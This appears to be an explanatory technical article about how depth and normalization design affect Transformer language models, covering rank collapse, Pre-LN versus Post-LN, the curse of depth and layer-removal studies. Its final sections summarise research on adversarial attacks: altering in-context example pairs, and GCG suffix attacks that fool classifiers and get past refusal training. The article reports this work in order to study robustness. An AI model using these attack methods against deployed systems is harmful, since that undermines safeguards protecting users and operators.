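In a typical text-generating model, every token can attend directly to the first one, so $r=1$. If $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound falls to 3% of its initial value after 32 layers. Limiting attention to nearby tokens raises $r$, and with $r=2$ the bound falls only to 85%.

Wu and colleagues showed that layer normalization can prevent rank collapse, depending on the value matrices, whereas Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role. Suppose two tokens have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and each gives 75% of its attention to itself and 25% to the other. Averaging turns them into $(1,0.5)$ and $(1,-0.5)$. If the value matrix then halves the first component, they become $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$. Repeating this shrinks both vectors, and the distance between them, toward zero. Normalizing them to their original length after each layer restores $(1,1)$ and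 $(1,-1)$ every time.

Cirrincione proves that normalization leaves the rank unchanged under mild conditions. The two results are compatible because in this example the rank is two with or without normalization, and normalization only keeps the difference from shrinking toward zero.

Residual connections and MLPs make total rank collapse unlikely in a trained Transformer, but tokens can still become too similar. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi et al., 2024) cites work in which the token vectors of untrained models became almost identical after only 12 layers. The paper's own analysis shows that dropout or smaller updates can prevent this. Rank collapse is the closest theoretical result to the claim that added layers disrupt attention, but it mainly describes attention without the rest of the architecture.

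### Why later layers change the stream less

Researchers call the usual placement of normalization, before each part of a layer, Pre-LN. It leaves the residual stream itself unnormalized:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+f_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)).$$

The input to $f_l$ has the same length in every layer, so the updates are about the same size at the start of training. The stream grows as it accumulates them.

As a simple case, suppose the stream starts with length 1 and each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream entering layer $l$, counting from 1, has length $\sqrt l$.

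| Layer | Length of the stream | Update relative to the stream | Change in direction | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 45° | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 27° | 0.11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 14° | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 7° | 0.008 |
| 256 | 16 | 6.3% | 3.6° | 0.002 |

Layers 1 and 64 add vectors of the same length, but layer 64's Block Influence is 38 times lower. The score therefore partly measures a layer's position, which is another reason to doubt that layers with low scores are unimportant.

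Kedia and colleagues derive the same kind of growth for untrained Pre-LN models, with the variance of the stream's components rising in proportion to depth. This relationship still held approximately in a 48-layer model after 100,000 training steps. They use the growth to explain why Gromov and colleagues could remove almost half the layers of Llama 2 70B with little effect on question answering. Training could offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

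### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame Pre-LN for the weakness of late layers. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and Llama 2 13B and measured MMLU accuracy. Many layers after the 18th could go with little effect, while removing early ones did much more harm. BERT-Large showed the opposite pattern on a reading-comprehension test. It uses Post-LN, the original design, which normalizes the stream after each addition:

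$$x_{l+1}=\mathrm{LN}(x_l+f_l(x_l)).$$

BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so the researchers also trained two models of 130 million weights that differed only in normalization. The late layers were easier to remove from the Pre-LN model, and the early layers from the Post-LN model. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports the same contrast and a likely cause. At the start of training, the gradient is small in the late layers under Pre-LN and in the early layers under Post-LN, so those layers learn less.

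The theory behind the curse of depth is less convincing than these experiments. The paper says that variance grows exponentially with depth, which would make very deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged. But its formula for the variance is

$$\sigma_l^2=\sigma_1^2\,\Theta\!\left(\prod_{k=1}^{l-1}\Big(1+\frac1{\sigma_k}\Big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". This formula rules out exponential growth. If $\sigma_k$ grew exponentially, the factors would approach 1 so quickly that the product would level off. Treated as an exact recursion, the formula gives growth of about $l^2/4$. Slower growth still makes later updates smaller relative to the stream, as the simple case shows, but it doesn't make them negligible.

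LayerNorm Scaling, the proposed remedy, multiplies the normalized input to layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. In a 12-layer model, it kept the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 under ordinary Pre-LN. It also lowered the perplexity of a model with a billion weights from 17.0 to 15.7.

It isn't obvious why this should make later layers more useful. If each update shrinks in proportion to its input, the update in layer 64 of the simple case falls from 12.5% of the stream's length to about 5%. The benefit must therefore come from how the weights develop during training, and it may depend on the setting. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports no discernible improvement in how models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights used their depth.

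### What the late layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten math word problems. The layers' contributions, measured relative to the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the model, especially those of attention, and grew again in the last few layers. A layer whose contribution is small by this measure can still matter to the prediction.

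Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, but it had little effect on what the later layers computed and almost none on later tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not produce results that other layers build on. This helps explain why a model can still work without one of these layers. It loses the layer's direct effect on the prediction, but the indirect effect is small because the later layers hardly depended on that layer.

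Harder problems didn't make the models rely more on their later layers. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5 14B from that of the much smaller 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread similar computations over more layers.

Depth still seems to help performance. Among 132 base models, deeper ones generally scored higher, even after adjusting for other size-related factors. But *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied depth at a fixed width and found that individual layers were less useful and more interchangeable in deeper models. Like Lad and colleagues' results, this suggests that greater depth adds redundancy.

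*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) appears to contradict the curse of depth. Chen and Wei removed layers one at a time from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 80 layers each, and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing one of the first few layers could push perplexity above 10,000. Beyond those layers, the damage started small and increased with depth, so the remaining early layers looked more redundant than the late ones.

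The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. Sun, Song and colleagues tested their large language models on MMLU, and multiple-choice scores can miss damage that perplexity detects, such as damage to the probabilities that the late layers refine. The models also differ in size, so a fair comparison would run both tests on the same models.

### Normalization designs for deep models

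Post-LN prevents the stream from growing but makes deep models hard to train. If an update is as large as the stream and at right angles to it, their sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long as the stream, and normalization scales it back down. The gradient returning along the residual path shrinks by the same factor at every part, so after 64 parts only $2^{-32}$ of it remains, about one four-billionth.

KEEL, the design proposed by Chen and Wei, gives the old stream much more weight before normalizing:

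$$x_{l+1}=\mathrm{LN}\big(Lx_l+f_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))\big).$$

Here $L$ counts attention parts and MLPs separately. The fraction of the gradient that remains is now about $(1+1/L^2)^{-L/2}$, or 99% for 64 parts. KEEL also makes the initial updates small, about $1/L$ of the stream. A small update therefore doesn't prevent a layer from learning something useful.

Chen and Wei trained models of different depths at the same width and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. They count each of a layer's two parts as a separate layer, so the depths given here are half of theirs. As depth increased from 32 to 512 layers, the average score rose from 37.9 to 57.9 with Pre-LN and from 39.6 to 60.9 with KEEL.

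These deeper models also had more weights. A layer has roughly $12d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, so a model with four times as many layers needs half the width to stay the same size. With about 3 billion weights, a Pre-LN model with 256 layers averaged 52.3 and a wider one with 64 layers averaged 52.2. The KEEL model with 256 layers averaged 55.5. At this size, changing the normalization helped much more than making the model deeper and narrower.

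*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers, including one that normalizes both before and after each sublayer, as in *Peri-LN* (2025). It also proposes a new design, which had the lowest loss at every depth tested.

| Design | New stream | Result in *LayerRoPE* |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | $\mathrm{LN}(x+f(x))$ | Training diverged from 192 layers |
| Pre-LN | $x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ | No improvement after 256 layers; worse at 512 |
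| LayerNorm Scaling | $x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)/\sqrt l)$ | Worse beyond 96 layers |
| Peri-LN | $x+\mathrm{LN}(f(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$ | Worse beyond 96 layers |

The 512-layer results come from one training run per design. They also measure loss, while Chen and Wei's averages measure benchmark performance. A model can have a lower loss and still do worse on a benchmark. For example, Chen and Wei's wide Pre-LN model had a lower training loss than the deep one but did worse on math word problems.

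### Useful layers are harder to lose

Making every layer useful should improve a model, but it may also leave less spare capacity to absorb damage. Sun, Song and colleagues found that removing late layers lowered accuracy on science questions more in a 130-million-weight model trained with LayerNorm Scaling than in the Pre-LN version. Chen and Wei trained a Pre-LN model and a KEEL model on the same data and found that removing early layers raised perplexity more in the KEEL model.

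Both studies therefore support the idea that a model with more useful layers is more sensitive to losing one. But they report how much each model's performance changes when it is damaged, not which damaged model performs better. If one model falls from 60% to 50% accuracy and another from 52% to 48%, the first loses more but is still more accurate.

Neither comparison involved corrupted weights or adversarial inputs. It is hard to predict how training a deeper model would affect its robustness to bit flips, because a single weight can be critical even in a model with many expendable layers.

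### Does depth protect against attacks?

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) varied the number of layers in small Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt (*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*). Each prompt contained 40 pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, where $x_i$ was a list of 20 numbers and $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ for some hidden $w$. The model had to predict $w\cdot x_q$ for a new input $x_q$. The attacker could change some of the pairs to make the model give a chosen wrong answer.

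The paper proves that one changed pair is enough against a simplified model with a single layer and no softmax. After training, that model predicts

$$\hat y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,x_i^\top Wx_q,$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs and $W$ is a learned matrix. The prediction changes in proportion to each $y_i$, with no upper limit. For example, if $M=40$ and $x_1^\top Wx_q=4$, raising $y_1$ by 10 raises the prediction by 1. An attacker can reach any answer by changing $y_1$ enough.

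Standard Transformers with softmax and MLPs were also vulnerable. In an eight-layer model, changing one $x_i$ was usually enough to bring the output close to the attacker's chosen answer, while attacks on the $y_i$ generally required changing several of them. The researchers tested depths from 2 to 16 layers at a fixed width of 256, so the models grew from 1.7 to 12.7 million weights. Neither the added depth nor the added size meaningfully improved robustness.

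Depth did seem to matter when the attacker prepared the changes on a different model. Attacks transferred well between small models trained from different random starting points, but poorly between larger ones. This could hinder an attacker who has only a similar model, but not one who has the target. Training on attacked prompts helped more directly, and models trained with three altered pairs per prompt also became much more robust when the attacker altered seven.

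This is a simple numerical task, and the models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to language models. Kedia and colleagues report that their deep Transformers were more robust in image classification, which is some evidence for depth, but those models also used a new initialization and scaling method that may explain part of the improvement. The 2026 depth experiments by Chen and Wei and in *LayerRoPE* measure loss or ordinary performance, so they can't show how a model responds to an attacker.

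### Robustness and language-model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of total model size, not depth. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, to classify text. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens to append to a text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that larger models wouldn't seem more robust just because they were more accurate.

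The effect of size depended on the task. On movie reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, and the differences between sizes were smaller.

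Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but these versions had received safety training. Adversarial training may explain part of this pattern. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more computation overall because each example took more to process.

Attackers still had the advantage at every model size tested. If the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often than before. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Larger models in these families usually differ in both width and depth, so extra layers alone can't be assumed to explain any of these trends.
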